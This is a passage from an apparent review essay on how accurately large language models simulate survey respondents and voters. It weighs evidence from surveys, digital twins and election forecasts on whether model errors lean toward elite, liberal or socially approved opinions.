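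A model can also look moderate because its strong views cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models looked moderate compared with American legislators on a single left–right scale. On a separate scale for civil rights, these models were more liberal than most Democratic members of Congress.

Questions on which experts agree for reasons unrelated to party would make a better test. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) assembled a set of such questions on carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. A centrist, a cautious voter and a follower of experts could easily give three different answers about genetically modified food.

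## Simulated respondents compared with real surveys

A simulated respondent should answer as the person it represents would, regardless of the opinions the model gives as its own. Researchers can check this because the real people behind the personas have usually answered the same questions in a survey. They can test whether the model predicts some people's answers less accurately than others', and whether its errors lean toward elite opinion. A model may well be less accurate for poor people without making their answers more like those of rich people.

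### How to simulate a survey

Argyle and colleagues popularised the method in 2023. They took the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, and had GPT-3 answer as those people. Later researchers have varied the details, but most simulated surveys follow the same steps:

1. Researchers choose a real survey that recorded its respondents' characteristics as well as their opinions.
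2. They turn a set of characteristics into a persona in ordinary sentences. One persona that Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, give as an example is a slightly liberal black man of 43 who does not attend church and doesn't like discussing politics with family and friends.
3. They add a survey question with its answer options and tell the model to choose one. The man of 43 has to say whether government spending to help people pay for health insurance should increase, decrease or stay the same.
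4. They repeat this for every persona, sometimes many times each because a model's answer depends partly on chance, and count the answers.
5. They compare the counts with the real respondents' answers.

According to the research notes *AI-generated survey data*, an early study by Argyle and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real vote choices in ANES data from 2012 to 2020. But vote choice is easy to predict when a persona includes a party, because most American partisans vote for their own party. The method failed for independents, whose personas don't include one.

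Chapala and colleagues followed a procedure from Sun and colleagues (2024), drawing each of eight characteristics separately, in its real proportions, instead of copying real people. The simulated population has the right mix of ages and parties but ignores any connection between the two, so some of the personas are implausible. Yet Sun and colleagues had found that personas made this way reproduced the overall ANES answers more closely than personas copied from real people did. This suggests that matching a survey's overall answers is weak evidence that a model can predict how individuals answer.

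### Too little variety and unstable results

Bisbee and colleagues (2024; also summarised in *AI-generated survey data*) raised the best-known early objections. They had ChatGPT play 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, 30 times each, and rate groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups. Simulated Democrats also liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

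Simulated answers that vary too little cause problems even when their average is right. The number of people a survey needs to interview depends on how much their answers vary. In one calculation about hostility between the parties, the simulated data implied that 33 people would be enough, while the real data implied about ten times as many.

The simulated data were worse at showing which characteristics go with which opinions. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on both sets of answers, estimating, for example, how ratings change with income when age, party and other characteristics stay constant. In 48% of cases the simulated estimate differed significantly from the real one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. The same prompt also produced different answers in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Changing the order of a person's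 characteristics in a prompt can also move an estimate of public opinion by ten points or more.

Some of the missing variety comes from having the model play one person at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* compared two ways of asking GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions. In one, the model answered 20 times as a member of a group, such as very conservative white women. In the other, it predicted in a single response what share of the group would choose each option. The paper compared both sets of results with real answers from a survey of about 60,000 Americans.

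The individual answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation that averaged 0.423 below the human one. The stated percentages implied slightly too much variation, averaging 0.042 above. The stated percentages were also closer than the individual answers to the group's real average opinion in 73% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The survey was already public when OpenAI trained the model, so its training data may have included it, but that would have helped both methods. A model that simulates a survey poorly can therefore still give a decent estimate of the group's opinions, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers and written percentages also suggested.

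### The pollsters' tests

Verasight, a survey company founded by academics, has published a series of tests since 2025. The first, *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), examined the popular method of giving a model the demographic and political traits of a real person. According to the main results, as quoted by the data website FlowingData, the simulations missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and voting intention in congressional elections by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

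Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. It also almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of the real respondents did. If the model answered "disapprove" for all of those people, that alone would raise disapproval by about three points, so a political lean may not explain the whole error.

Errors were larger for smaller groups. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later put the average group error in that first study at 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. Some of this error comes from the human survey. A sample of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a 30-point gap between their answers and those of their simulated counterparts overstates the simulation's error.

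Giving models more information about respondents did not reliably improve the simulations. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulations with a representative survey of 1,500 adults. They switched to GPT-5, had it reason before answering, and added data on whether each person had voted and an indicator of their attitudes. The simulations could approximate the results of very common poll questions but failed on most new ones. One would expect this if the models had partly learned the usual results of familiar polls from news coverage.

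In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight later tested THESEUS, a system of digital twins. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real poll, ten times as many interviews would cut the random sampling error by about two-thirds, so nearly all the error here came from the model.

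The error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for everyone together. Verasight explains that the system pulled every group toward an even split. Such errors can cancel out when the groups are combined. Suppose 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans approve of a president, and a simulation estimates 23% and 77%. It is 13 points off for each party, but if the parties are equally large, its overall figure of 50% is correct.

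*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), a September 2026 report from the Pew Research Center, compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls and concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

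Pew's simulated groups, like Bisbee and colleagues' simulated partisans, were too far apart, while THESEUS's parties were too close together. A difference in method could explain this. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, a model that gives every persona its party's typical answer turns a 20-point gap into one of nearly 100 points. A model that hedges its answer for each persona would shrink the gap.

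The pollsters' results differ on which party's supporters models predict worse. Pew found larger errors for Republicans, which would fit a model that leans left, but THESEUS did worse on Democrats. Pew also found larger errors for Black Americans, which a general difficulty with conservative opinion would not explain, because Black Americans vote mostly for Democrats.

### Digital twins and the 75% figure

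The most detailed evidence about individuals comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University. It used a panel of Americans who had each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, and then answered as that person.

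Peng and colleagues then invited the panel back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. Altogether 1,784 people took part. Each study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had publicly recorded beforehand what they would measure. They compared people with their own twins on 164 outcomes:

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
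|---|---|---|
| Random choice, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and all 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds like getting three answers in four right, but the measure gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |human answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

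If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Always answering 4 would score 0.71 on average even if people's real answers were spread evenly over the scale, so scores should be compared with a baseline well above zero. The twins closed about 32% of the gap between random and perfect answers, and the model with no personal information closed 28%. Once the model had the 14 demographic facts, adding the 500 answers made no significant difference to its accuracy.

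The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too, and the extra information did improve it. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people.

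Pollsters may not need to predict individuals' answers, so the average answer is a fairer test for polling. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 of a standard deviation. A random sample of eight people would typically miss by about that much, and Peng and colleagues put the equivalent at ten. This is a poor result for a technology that companies sell as a replacement for large surveys, and creating more twins would not help.

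Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the panel's data, but none did much better. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. These models are all about a year old or more, so newer ones might do better, though newer models did not in Verasight's tests.

Earlier twins had seemed far more impressive. Peng and colleagues describe a study that built twins from two-hour interviews and reported a "relative accuracy" of 85% on a standard American survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. If people match their earlier answers 80% of the time and twins match them 68% of the time, relative accuracy is 85%. This measure reasonably allows for human inconsistency, but it doesn't show how well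 a model would have done without the interview.

Some evidence also suggests that twins improve when they are based on better information about people. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applies Peng and colleagues' benchmarks to simulations based on people's own accounts of themselves. The answers from these simulations were closer to the participants' answers than to the base model's, whereas the Columbia twins' answers were closer to those the model would have given without any information about the participants. In the same tests, persona-based simulations still showed strong stereotyping, as the Columbia twins had.

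### Whose answers models predict worst

Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a twin's accuracy from the participant's demographic characteristics. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

The result for education and income fits the elite-skew hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and showed better quantitative intuition than the humans did, so on such questions they would match well-informed people best, regardless of politics. Educated people may also answer surveys more consistently, which would make them easier to predict. The accuracy measure may also favour moderates. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin that answers near the middle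 of a scale can't be very far from a person who does the same.

When a survey measures what the public knows, simulated answers that show too much knowledge are a kind of elite skew. A company that used digital twins to find out how many customers understand its fees would overestimate the number. But a model can make this error without having absorbed elite opinion, if it fails to leave out facts that it has learned and many people have not.

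Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, compared two Chinese and two American models on people from both countries. They gave each model the characteristics of 2,457 ANES respondents and of 2,000 people from a Chinese online survey, and counted how often it picked the person's actual answer. They broke down by income and education the results for two questions, one about whether the law should permit abortion (in the US) and one about whether a rich person deserves better medical services (in China). Each cell below gives the less advantaged group first:

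| Model | China: low / high income | China: no degree / degree | US: under $35,000 / over $90,000 | US: no degree / degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% / 50% | 24% / 33% | 49% / 56% | 46% / 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55% / 42% | 55% / 53% | 34% / 43% | 39% / 41% |
| GPT-4o | 12% / 50% | 16% / 33% | 39% / 37% | 43% / 36% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11% / 27% | 24% / 33% | 42% / 49% | 40% / 49% |

Three of the four models did much worse on low-income Chinese people than on high-income ones. The Chinese question had four possible answers, so guessing at random would get 25% right. Scores of 11% to 14% mean the models regularly chose answers that few low-income respondents gave.

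Qwen appears to be the exception, but it gave the same answer for 99.89% of low-income personas, and somewhat more than half of the real people happened to give that answer too. A model can misrepresent the poor by portraying them as all thinking alike, as well as by skewing toward elite views.

The differences were smaller among Americans, and they were reversed for GPT-4o, which was more accurate for people without degrees. Moderates were not easy to predict here, although they had been for the Columbia twins. On abortion, Qwen, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted exactly 35.6% of moderates correctly, which suggests that all three predicted the same answer for every moderate.

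The Chinese figures come from an unusual sample. About 83% of the 2,000 people had degrees, so at least 540 of the 878 with low incomes must have had one. Some of these may have been students or recent graduates. Qi and colleagues also made this breakdown for only one question in each country, which they picked because the models differed so much on it.

A simulation can be less accurate for people without degrees without leaning toward elites. Suppose half of the people without degrees support a policy, and the simulation assigns each of them "support" or "oppose" by coin toss. It will get only about half of the individuals right, but its estimate of the group's support will be almost perfect. If it gets 90% of graduates right and its errors all turn opponents into supporters, it will overstate graduates' support by ten points. Its estimate of overall support is then worse for graduates,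 even though it predicts their individual answers better.

Accuracy scores don't show whether a model leans toward elite opinion, because they don't record which wrong answers it gave. On the Chinese question, the models might have given poor people the opinions of rich ones, which would be an elite skew. They might instead have overestimated how much the poor resent privileges for the rich, a stereotype that would push the estimate away from elite opinion.

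### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert and colleagues test whether models' errors favour particular kinds of people. They describe two existing views. Supporters of simulated respondents hold that models represent the public well enough to replace human research subjects, a view the paper calls "representativity". Critics hold that models have a "social bias", meaning that their answers resemble those of some social groups more than others. A skew toward educated or wealthy people would be one example.

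If models were representative, their survey answers should vary across society as people's do. If they had a social bias, their answers should vary too little and resemble those of the same sort of people across questions. In that case, a model that answers like a liberal graduate on immigration should also do so on religion or work.

Boelaert and colleagues gave survey questionnaires to language models. On any single question, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, matching only a small part of society, but the part they matched changed at random from one question to the next. They call this pattern "machine bias". They agree with critics that models cannot yet replace people in research on opinions and attitudes, but think the critics are probably wrong about why.

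This is the best evidence against a general elite skew in simulated surveys. It also explains why thousands of simulated people can give very uniform and very wrong answers on one topic while the same model does well on another. Such errors would mostly cancel out across many topics, but not in a single poll.

Qi and colleagues' American results fit machine bias fairly well. On abortion, GPT-4o predicted 60% of Republicans correctly but only 22% of Democrats, because it simulated Democrats as less liberal than they were. Llama predicted 33% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats correctly. Two American companies trained these models, presumably on much of the same public text. If an elite lean in that text determined the simulated answers, the models should not have erred in opposite directions on the same question.

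Machine bias also makes small studies risky. Suppose the errors on single topics are random, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average error over nine topics will then have a standard deviation of five points, so a researcher who asks about nine topics could easily mistake chance for a five-point lean.

Elites are not always to the left of the public, so an elite skew could look random to a researcher who measured only left and right. But Boelaert and colleagues compared models with groups in society, and a model that always followed elites should have kept matching the same groups. Their finding is therefore harder to attribute to an elite skew than one based on a left–right scale, provided that the groups they used identified elites.

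### The pull toward approved answers

Other researchers do find a consistent direction. People in surveys often give the answer they think others will approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Models that simulate respondents seem to do something similar, and this may be the same politeness that Lyman and colleagues saw in post-trained models.

Chapala and colleagues tested this with ten ANES questions and three post-trained models, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. For the nine questions that had one, they marked the most socially desirable answer, usually the more inclusive or supportive option. On health insurance, for example, it was to increase spending. They calculated a signed gap, which is positive when the simulated answers lean further toward the desirable option than the real ones do. The simulated answers were persistently biased in that direction,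 though not on every question.

It is hard to say whether this pull is moral, political or social, because on every question where Chapala and colleagues could identify a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one. Left and right differed strongly on most of these questions. They differed only weakly on drug addiction and gender roles, so a bias there would be easier to separate from a political lean.

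Asking how "this respondent" would answer, instead of asking the model what it thought, reliably reduced the pull toward socially approved answers in the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini. Models give more of these answers when a prompt suggests that someone is judging them, and the indirect wording may reduce that effect. If so, part of the bias comes from how the model responds to being questioned, and it may have more realistic information about the public than its simulated answers suggest.

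The human answers are an imperfect benchmark here because real respondents also try to look good. If they overstate their tolerance in a survey, a simulation that gives even more tolerant answers will be further from what people privately think.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, used a method that makes it harder for people to guess which answer will look good. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people whose characteristics vary at random, so nobody has to say outright what they think of Muslims or women. The researchers ran four such experiments, each with about 500 Americans or Germans, and gave the same descriptions to eleven Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The models were not given personas, so the experiments test their default judgments.

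In one experiment, Germans chose among seven levels of closeness they would accept with each person, the lowest being to keep the person out of the country and the highest to have them in the family. They gave lower ratings to Muslims, people from mainly Muslim countries, people who spoke no German and, above all, the unemployed. Most models also gave lower ratings for unemployment and poor German. But some rated people from Syria significantly higher than people from Poland or Ukraine, and some rated non-religious people below Muslims. The models also tended to rate men below women, by up to 0.26 points, although the Germans showed no significant difference.

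A general tendency to be nice doesn't explain the effect, because it would have raised the ratings of unemployed people too. Weeber and colleagues find that the effect was strongest in post-trained models and on subjects that tests of AI bias usually cover, such as gender and race. They suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers behaviour learned in post-training. The models still showed negative associations with the same groups in less explicit tests.

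Peng and colleagues' twins, whose personas contained hundreds of a person's own answers, leaned in a similar direction. They rated people as fairer and more trustworthy than their human counterparts did. Their answers also expressed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone and more support for government regulation of fees. The twins' answers correlated less with the real ones on political topics and on topics where social desirability was prominent.

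Adding detail to a persona can even make the lean worse. DAPLab, a Columbia research lab that works on these twins, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer personas lead to more progressive results. The extra facts could make a simulation less like the real person if they give the model more material for an agreeable character.

### What each account explains

Machine bias and social desirability can both affect a model's answers, because it may have learned an approved answer to some questions and not to others. Social desirability explains the reversed ratings of Syrians and Poles, the twins' generosity with their taxes and the excess support for inclusive policies. It does not explain why GPT-4o's simulated Democrats were too conservative on abortion, or why Qwen gave nearly every simulated poor Chinese person the same answer about medical care, results that are easier to understand as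 machine bias.

The pattern a study finds could therefore depend on its choice of questions. A survey about race, gender and welfare would show errors that consistently lean one way, while one that also covered art, foreign aid and school textbooks might show errors in every direction. Chapala and colleagues chose mostly questions with an approved answer, and they warn that most of the average effects they found from rewording do not generalise beyond those questions.

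Stereotyping explains Pew's exaggerated differences between groups better than either account does. Peng and colleagues' full twins had hundreds of other answers to draw on, yet they were closer to twins based on demographic facts alone than to the real people. A model that stereotypes might make a simulated working-class conservative more conservative than most real ones, and so further from elites.

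The model's overstated disapproval of Trump could reflect an elite skew, since American graduates disapprove of him more than other people do. It could also reflect a liberal lean, the influence of critical news coverage, or random error by one model on one topic.

The Columbia twins' views on technology may show an elite skew that is neither liberal nor especially polite. The twins accepted hiring algorithms more readily than their human counterparts and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If the graduates in the panel shared these views and the participants without degrees did not, the twins of those without degrees would be erring toward graduates' opinions. Peng and colleagues have published the answers along with each participant's education and income, so other researchers could check this.

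## Simulated electorates compared with election results

Elections have an advantage over surveys as a test of simulated respondents. Officials count the votes, so the benchmark has no sampling error. Researchers can also record a forecast before anyone knows the result, but few have done so. Most simulated elections were already over when the simulation ran, and the model's training data probably included coverage of many of them.

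### From simulated votes to a result

A simulated election uses three numbers for each persona: how many real people it stands for (w), how likely it is to vote (t), and how likely it is to choose a given party if it does (p). Adding up over all personas gives the party's share:

predicted share = Σ(w × t × p) / Σ(w × t)

The weights usually come from poststratification. Researchers divide the population into small groups, such as white women over 65 without degrees in Ohio, look up each group's true size, and weight the personas to match. A group that makes up 2% of a state's adults gets 2% of the weight, however many personas represent it.

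Some researchers have each persona name a party, which makes the probability of a Republican vote either 0 or 1. Others have the model give a probability. Suppose 55% of middle-aged men in a state vote Republican. A model that names the most likely party for each of these men will have all of them vote Republican. A model that gives each man a 55% probability of voting Republican will reproduce the group's actual vote share.

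Large errors in simulated turnout can have little effect on a party's predicted vote share. Suppose 40% of adults have degrees, 60% of them vote, and 10% of those voters choose a populist party. Of adults without degrees, 42% vote, and 20% of those voters choose the party. Turnout is then 49%, and the party gets 15.1% of the vote. If a model predicts 83% turnout in both groups, it overstates turnout by 34 points but puts the party's share at 16%, less than one point too high.

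American forecasters usually report the margin between the two main parties, and errors in the margin are twice as large as errors in a party's share. If the forecast was a tie and a party wins 52% to 48%, the forecast is off by two points on the party's share and four points on the margin.

### When the model has read about the election

Contamination in a simulated election can come from more than the result itself, because the model's training data almost certainly also includes articles about how men, graduates or farmers voted. This contamination is especially hard to detect because it improves each persona's answer without the result ever appearing in the model's output.

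Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing an election that took place after the model's training text ended. Argyle and colleagues' original study, *Out of One, Many* (2022), included one such election, in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, yet its simulated votes matched those of real survey respondents at least as well for 2020 as for 2012 and 2016. Memory of the result can't explain the match for 2020, though partisans' votes are easy to predict in any year.

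Another approach is to test the model's recall of election results. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) asked models for the vote percentages in past American and German elections. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, measured the error in both the models' direct recall and their simulated votes. The simulations with GPT-4o models came about as close to the result as late polls by three Czech agencies. But the agencies interviewed people before the vote, and OpenAI released GPT-4o more than two years after it.

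*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) tests a simulation on six South Korean elections from 2017 to 2025, and holds out the local elections of June 2022 to test a component added to the simulation. That component was developed without the 2022 results, but the underlying language model may well have been trained on them, so the test may not be fully held out.

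If a model's training data covers an election, success in simulating that election is hard to interpret. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a model to forecast the next election if it can't reproduce one covered in its training data.

### German votes in 2017

*Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2024), an early test outside the United States, simulated 1,905 people who had told a German election survey how they voted in 2017. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz chose that election because GPT-3.5's training text ran to 2021. The German-language personas included each person's education, income, religiosity, party attachment and views on immigration and inequality. GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about each person's vote five times.

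On average, 46% of the simulated votes matched the real ones. An ordinary regression using the same facts scored 0.62, but it had the advantage of being fitted to these same respondents. GPT-3.5 overestimated the Greens, the Left party and non-voters, and underestimated the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP) and small parties. Its figures for the two largest parties, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, did not differ significantly from the survey's.

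An elite skew could explain why GPT-3.5 predicted too many Green voters and too few AfD voters, since the Greens do well among German graduates and the AfD does not. The model also predicted too few FDP voters, which doesn't fit an elite skew because they tend to be well off. Von der Heyde and colleagues attribute both shortfalls to the model's heavy reliance on party attachment. Only half of the people who voted for the AfD, the FDP or a small party felt attached to it, so the model could not use attachment to predict how the other half voted.

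In the survey, people who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote AfD, but GPT-3.5 reproduced only the first pattern. It also gave too little weight to education and income when distinguishing AfD voters from Green, Left and FDP voters. An educated writer's stereotype of the AfD would probably have emphasized education, so these errors look more like ignorance of German politics than an elite view of it.

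*Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) found a different pattern with a similar model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model scored above 0.80 when simulating voters of the AfD and the two largest parties, but much worse on voters of the FDP, the Greens and the Left. The paper attributes the lower scores to strategic voting, in which people support a smaller party to influence the next coalition. If a dislike of populists in the training text had made AfD voters hard to simulate, the model should have scored poorly on them here too.

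### The European Parliament elections of 2024

The German researchers then attempted a real forecast, described in *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025). They used data on 26,047 eligible voters from all 27 member states, who had been interviewed for the EU's Eurobarometer survey in mid-2023. In June 2024, they gave GPT-4-Turbo each person's age, gender, education, occupation, class and type of home area, along with their interest in politics, left–right position, trust in the EU and views on European integration. The personas did not include party attachment or past vote. The researchers asked the model to predict whether each person would vote and for whom.

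The forecast did badly by every measure. Predicted turnout averaged 83%, while actual turnout averaged 49%. The model named the winning party in 11 of 27 countries. On average, it ranked only 8% of a country's parties correctly, and in the median country it ranked none correctly. Average errors in vote share were between 7 and 15 points, which is very large given that many of the parties get less than 15% of the vote.

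The errors varied by country and language:

- Predictions were better for Western countries with widely used languages and worst for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages.
- Turnout estimates were better where many people actually voted, as one would expect if the model overestimated turnout almost everywhere. Compulsory voting in some countries made no difference to them.
- For party shares, English prompts worked better than native-language ones in Germany and Sweden but slightly worse in France and Poland.
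- Removing the four attitudes made the predictions even worse, whatever the language.

Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns, with larger errors on turnout and smaller ones on party shares. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, could not do the task and often replied that it was difficult to say. Only the GPT forecast could have been made before the vote, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

The two results together suggest that the models predicted turnout poorly, not that they consistently attributed graduates' behaviour to everyone. Overestimating turnout could reflect an elite skew, because educated people vote more than others, but in the 2017 study GPT-3.5 produced too many non-voters.

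The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany, GPT underestimated the far right, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024). The far-right AfD won 15.9% of the German vote (European Parliament, *Breakdown of national parties and political groups*, 2024). GPT's overestimate of turnout is unlikely to have caused this error. If AfD supporters vote less often than others, assuming that nearly everyone votes should have raised the party's share, as in the example above.

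The models underestimated the AfD in 2017 and 2024, but that doesn't show that they underestimate populist parties in general. Parties that are neither green nor left-wing include mainstream conservatives and liberals as well as right-wing populists, and the size of an error doesn't show whether a party was overestimated or underestimated. Some political scientists also count Germany's Left party as populist, and GPT-3.5 overestimated it. The evidence fits a bias toward green and left-wing parties better than a bias against populism, though a model could also know more about the older and larger parties in the West.

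### Simulating the 2024 presidential election

Americans choose mainly between two parties, which makes a partisan lean easier to see. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, created over 330,000 artificial voters from census and commercial data and tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest gave only demographic facts, such as age, occupation, income and place of residence. The next added the parties' policies and the candidates' biographies. The last had the model guess where the person stood between liberal and conservative, then use that guess to predict the vote.

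These are the average errors toward the Democrats in competitive states in 2024, in points of the two-party vote share:

| Model | Demographic facts only | With policies and biographies | With guessed ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4 | 26.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 72B | not tested | not tested | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | not tested | 14.6 |

An error of 21 points in vote share is 43 points in margin, enough to turn a tied state into one of the most Democratic in the country. All four models, American and Chinese alike, erred toward the Democrats. This is the clearest sign in any election simulation that models lean toward the party most American college graduates prefer.

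The lean was not constant, though. When Yu and colleagues used demographic facts about real ANES respondents from 2016, GPT-4o's simulated vote was 63% Republican, compared with 47.7% among the respondents themselves. A model that simply projected a graduate's preferences onto everyone should not have overestimated the Republican vote in 2016, since Trump was the candidate both then and in 2024.

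Having the model guess each respondent's ideology first removed most of the lean. But in the 2016 test, these guesses produced a slightly more accurate total than the respondents' real ideologies did, so they may have introduced other errors that happened to offset the lean. The simulated votes also depended too heavily on ideology, which accounted for 75% of the variation in GPT-4o's simulated votes for 2024, compared with 44% among real voters.

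Yu and colleagues warned that the 2020 results might reflect memorization and used 2024 as a cleaner test. Memorization turned out to help little. With demographic facts alone, GPT-4o's average error was 22.8 points for 2020, which was in its training data, and 21.4 for 2024, which was not. With guessed ideology, it also did better on 2024 than on 2020. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different states, but a model that answers for one person at a time evidently doesn't adjust its answers to match a total it has memorized.

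### What calling the winner proves

*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states of 2024. It correctly predicted that Trump would win six of them, but put Harris ahead by 0.17 points in Nevada. Repeating the 2020 result would have got only one of the seven states right. The main model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max from April 2024, so its training data couldn't have included the outcome.

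But swing states tend to move together, so six correct calls are closer to one success than to six. The researchers also published the simulation after the election. Even when a model has no access to the result, its designers may know it when they choose which version to present.

Such choices seem to have mattered. In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave the simulated voters eight personal characteristics but no information about the campaign. Harris led the simulated vote in Georgia by 53.8% to 37.4%, while polls in September 2024 had her ahead by less than half a point. The main simulation added summaries of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, and Trump won the state. Because adding these summaries changed the result so much, the forecast depends heavily on how they were written.

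Zhou and colleagues chose the characteristics partly by checking them against the 2020 result. They kept education because adding it corrected the predicted winner in Wisconsin. But in California, Georgia and Michigan, it moved the estimates further toward the Democrats and away from the actual result. In Georgia, the estimated Republican share fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, while Trump won 49.9% of the two-party vote. Most Americans don't have a degree, and those who don't are more Republican, so there was no obvious reason for adding education to help the Democrats. The change resembles the "blue-shift" that DAPLab saw when it added detail to digital twins.

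Predicting the winner of all 50 states is a weak test, because 44 of them voted for the same party in 2020 and 2024. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 election with about 330,000 voters modelled on real social-media users. Its model gave each voter's probability of choosing Harris instead of writing an answer, and was shown the candidates' names in both orders. It predicted state winners as well as simulations that write their answers, but it got the vote shares wrong and still had a partisan lean. The model dates from 2026, so its training text may have included the result.

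Companies sell simulations like these, but there is little sound evidence of how accurate they have been. Semafor, cited by von der Heyde and colleagues, reported the day after the 2024 election that the startup Aaru was defending its wrong predictions. Picking the wrong winner in a close election is weak evidence of a political lean, and many ordinary polls were wrong too.

### Verasight's forecast of the 2026 Senate elections

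The best test so far is a forecast of the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, reported in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations can't replace them. A company that sells simulations might have built a better one. But Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election, so the results could not have influenced them.

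Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races. It adjusted a table of 21 million small population groups to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 national figures for party identification. It then drew 1,000 personas for each state and used GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day. The election results were preliminary counts as of 5 November, so the final errors may differ a little.

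| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing the average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. For the simulation, it is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0. About two-thirds of the simulation's extra squared error compared with the polls came from its larger lean, and the rest came from misjudging individual states. If neither method had leaned, the polls' advantage would have been under a point.

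The difference of one correctly called winner means almost nothing. The two leans are more informative, but they come from a single election in which many races moved the same way. The 14 races therefore provide much less evidence about a lean than 14 separate elections would.

### Where the Republican lean could come from

The simulation was too favourable to Republicans. American graduates vote mostly for Democrats, so a model that projected their preferences onto everyone should have been too favourable to Democrats. This result counts against a simple liberal lean in current models' election forecasts, but the personas may have caused the error.

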